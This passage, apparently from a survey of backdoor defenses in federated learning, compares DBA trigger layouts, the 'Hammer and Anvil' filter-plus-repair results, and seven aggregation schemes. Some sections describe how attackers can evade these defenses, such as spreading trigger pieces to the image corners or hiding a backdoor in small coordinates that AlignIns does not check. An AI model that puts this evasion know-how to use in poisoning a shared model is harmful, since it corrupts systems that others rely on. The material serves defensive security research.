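| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% |

The low ASRs that Lockdown and AlignIns achieved under DBA are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. *BackFed* also found DBA weaker than a fixed pattern, and attributed this to random client selection, which makes the pieces of the trigger arrive in different rounds.

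The position of the trigger pieces also matters. DBA normally places them close together in one corner of the image. With this layout on CIFAR-10, the ASR 100 rounds after the attack was 9.6 points lower than with the full trigger. When Lian and colleagues moved the pieces to the four corners, it was 16.6 points higher than with the full trigger.

Measuring only the full trigger can also miss part of the backdoor. In models trained on separate pieces, the most effective single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that used DBA as a baseline, and none reported the ASR of single pieces. In principle, a defense could stop the full trigger and leave a piece working, but that didn't happen when Lian and colleagues repaired backdoored models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs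 triggers and trains the model to ignore them.

These results cover only image patches, with five runs per setting. Even when all five runs favor the same side, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625, so the smaller effects are tentative.

### The gap between filtering and removal

A defense can pass all of these tests and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains such failures by the distance δ between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Filters and robust aggregation rules stop attacks with a large δ. Methods that repair the finished model, such as further training on clean data, remove backdoors with a small δ, because only small changes are easy to undo without damaging the model.

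Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defenses stop overlapping ranges of distances, leaving an attacker no way past both. Suppose a filter rejects any malicious update with a distance above 3, and the repair step removes any backdoor with a distance below 2. An attacker at 2.5 gets past both. If the filter's limit were 1.5 instead, at least one defense would stop the attacker at every distance.

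The tests use an attacker who knows the server's rule and settings and sees every honest update before sending its own. The model is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The repair step fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean images and limits the size of each training step. In the table, "more than 8" means eight malicious clients did not break the defense.

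| Defense | Attackers needed | ASR | Attackers needed, with repair | ASR, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% |

Repair alone failed against one attacker, with an ASR of 87.5%. Combining it with the first three filters helped a lot, but Fenaux and colleagues are generous in calling these combinations undefeated. They appear to treat an ASR below 50% as a success for the defense, and a backdoor that works 35.5% of the time is still dangerous. The three combinations also reached only about 75% to 80% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the undefended model with eight attackers. With non-IID data, their ASRs were similar, between 12.6% and 37.9%.

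The attacks on the combinations were the same ones Fenaux and colleagues had designed for the filters alone. They argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the combination, because it gets the largest possible δ past the filter. This assumes that distance alone determines how well a backdoor survives repair. Neurotoxin's results suggest that the choice of coordinates matters too, since it affects how long a backdoor lasts. The ordinary version of Neurotoxin failed against all three combinations, but an attacker who optimized against the filter and the repair together might do better.

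Fenaux and colleagues also designed an attack on AlignIns but did not run it. The attack would keep honest values in each update's largest coordinates and put the backdoor in the small ones, whose signs AlignIns doesn't check. A server that also discarded the coordinates it doesn't check would block this, as FedSECA does when it keeps only the largest tenth of each update. The attacker would then have to put the backdoor in the large coordinates, where the vote can catch it.

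Most of the seven schemes act on client updates during training, so they belong with the filters. Lockdown comes closest to combining filtering and repair, because its final vote also repairs the finished model. That vote needs no clean data, unlike the repair step in *Hammer and Anvil*.

### The seven schemes side by side

The schemes differ most in whether they evaluate coordinates, layers or whole clients. In the table, "totals" means that the server needs only sums over clients, so secure aggregation could work if clients can't send invalid values.

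| Scheme | What clients vote on | What the server removes | What counts as an outlier | What the server must know | Backdoor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR | The sign of each coordinate | Nothing; it reverses the step where the vote is close | A coordinate with a low vote total | Totals, and a threshold that depends on the number of attackers | By its designers and others |
| SparseFed | No formal vote | All but the k largest changes, which it holds back for later rounds | No test of clients, but it shortens long updates | Totals, if clients clip their own updates | One text backdoor by its designers, F3BA by others |
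| FedSECA | The sign of each coordinate, with less weight for clients that often disagree | Small values and values with the losing sign | A client that disagrees with most others | Every update, but not the number of attackers | None |
| LASA | No formal vote | Small values and single layers of an update | A layer with an unusual length or share of positive values | Every update, and two limits | None |
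| FRL | The ranking of network connections | The lower-ranked half of each layer | No test of clients | Totals | By its designers only |
| Lockdown | Which parameters to keep | Parameters that too few clients hold, after training | A parameter in few masks | Every client's mask, and a threshold | By its designers and others |
| AlignIns | The sign of each coordinate, as a reference for judging clients | Whole updates | A client with an unusual direction or level of agreement | Every update, and two limits | By its designers and others |
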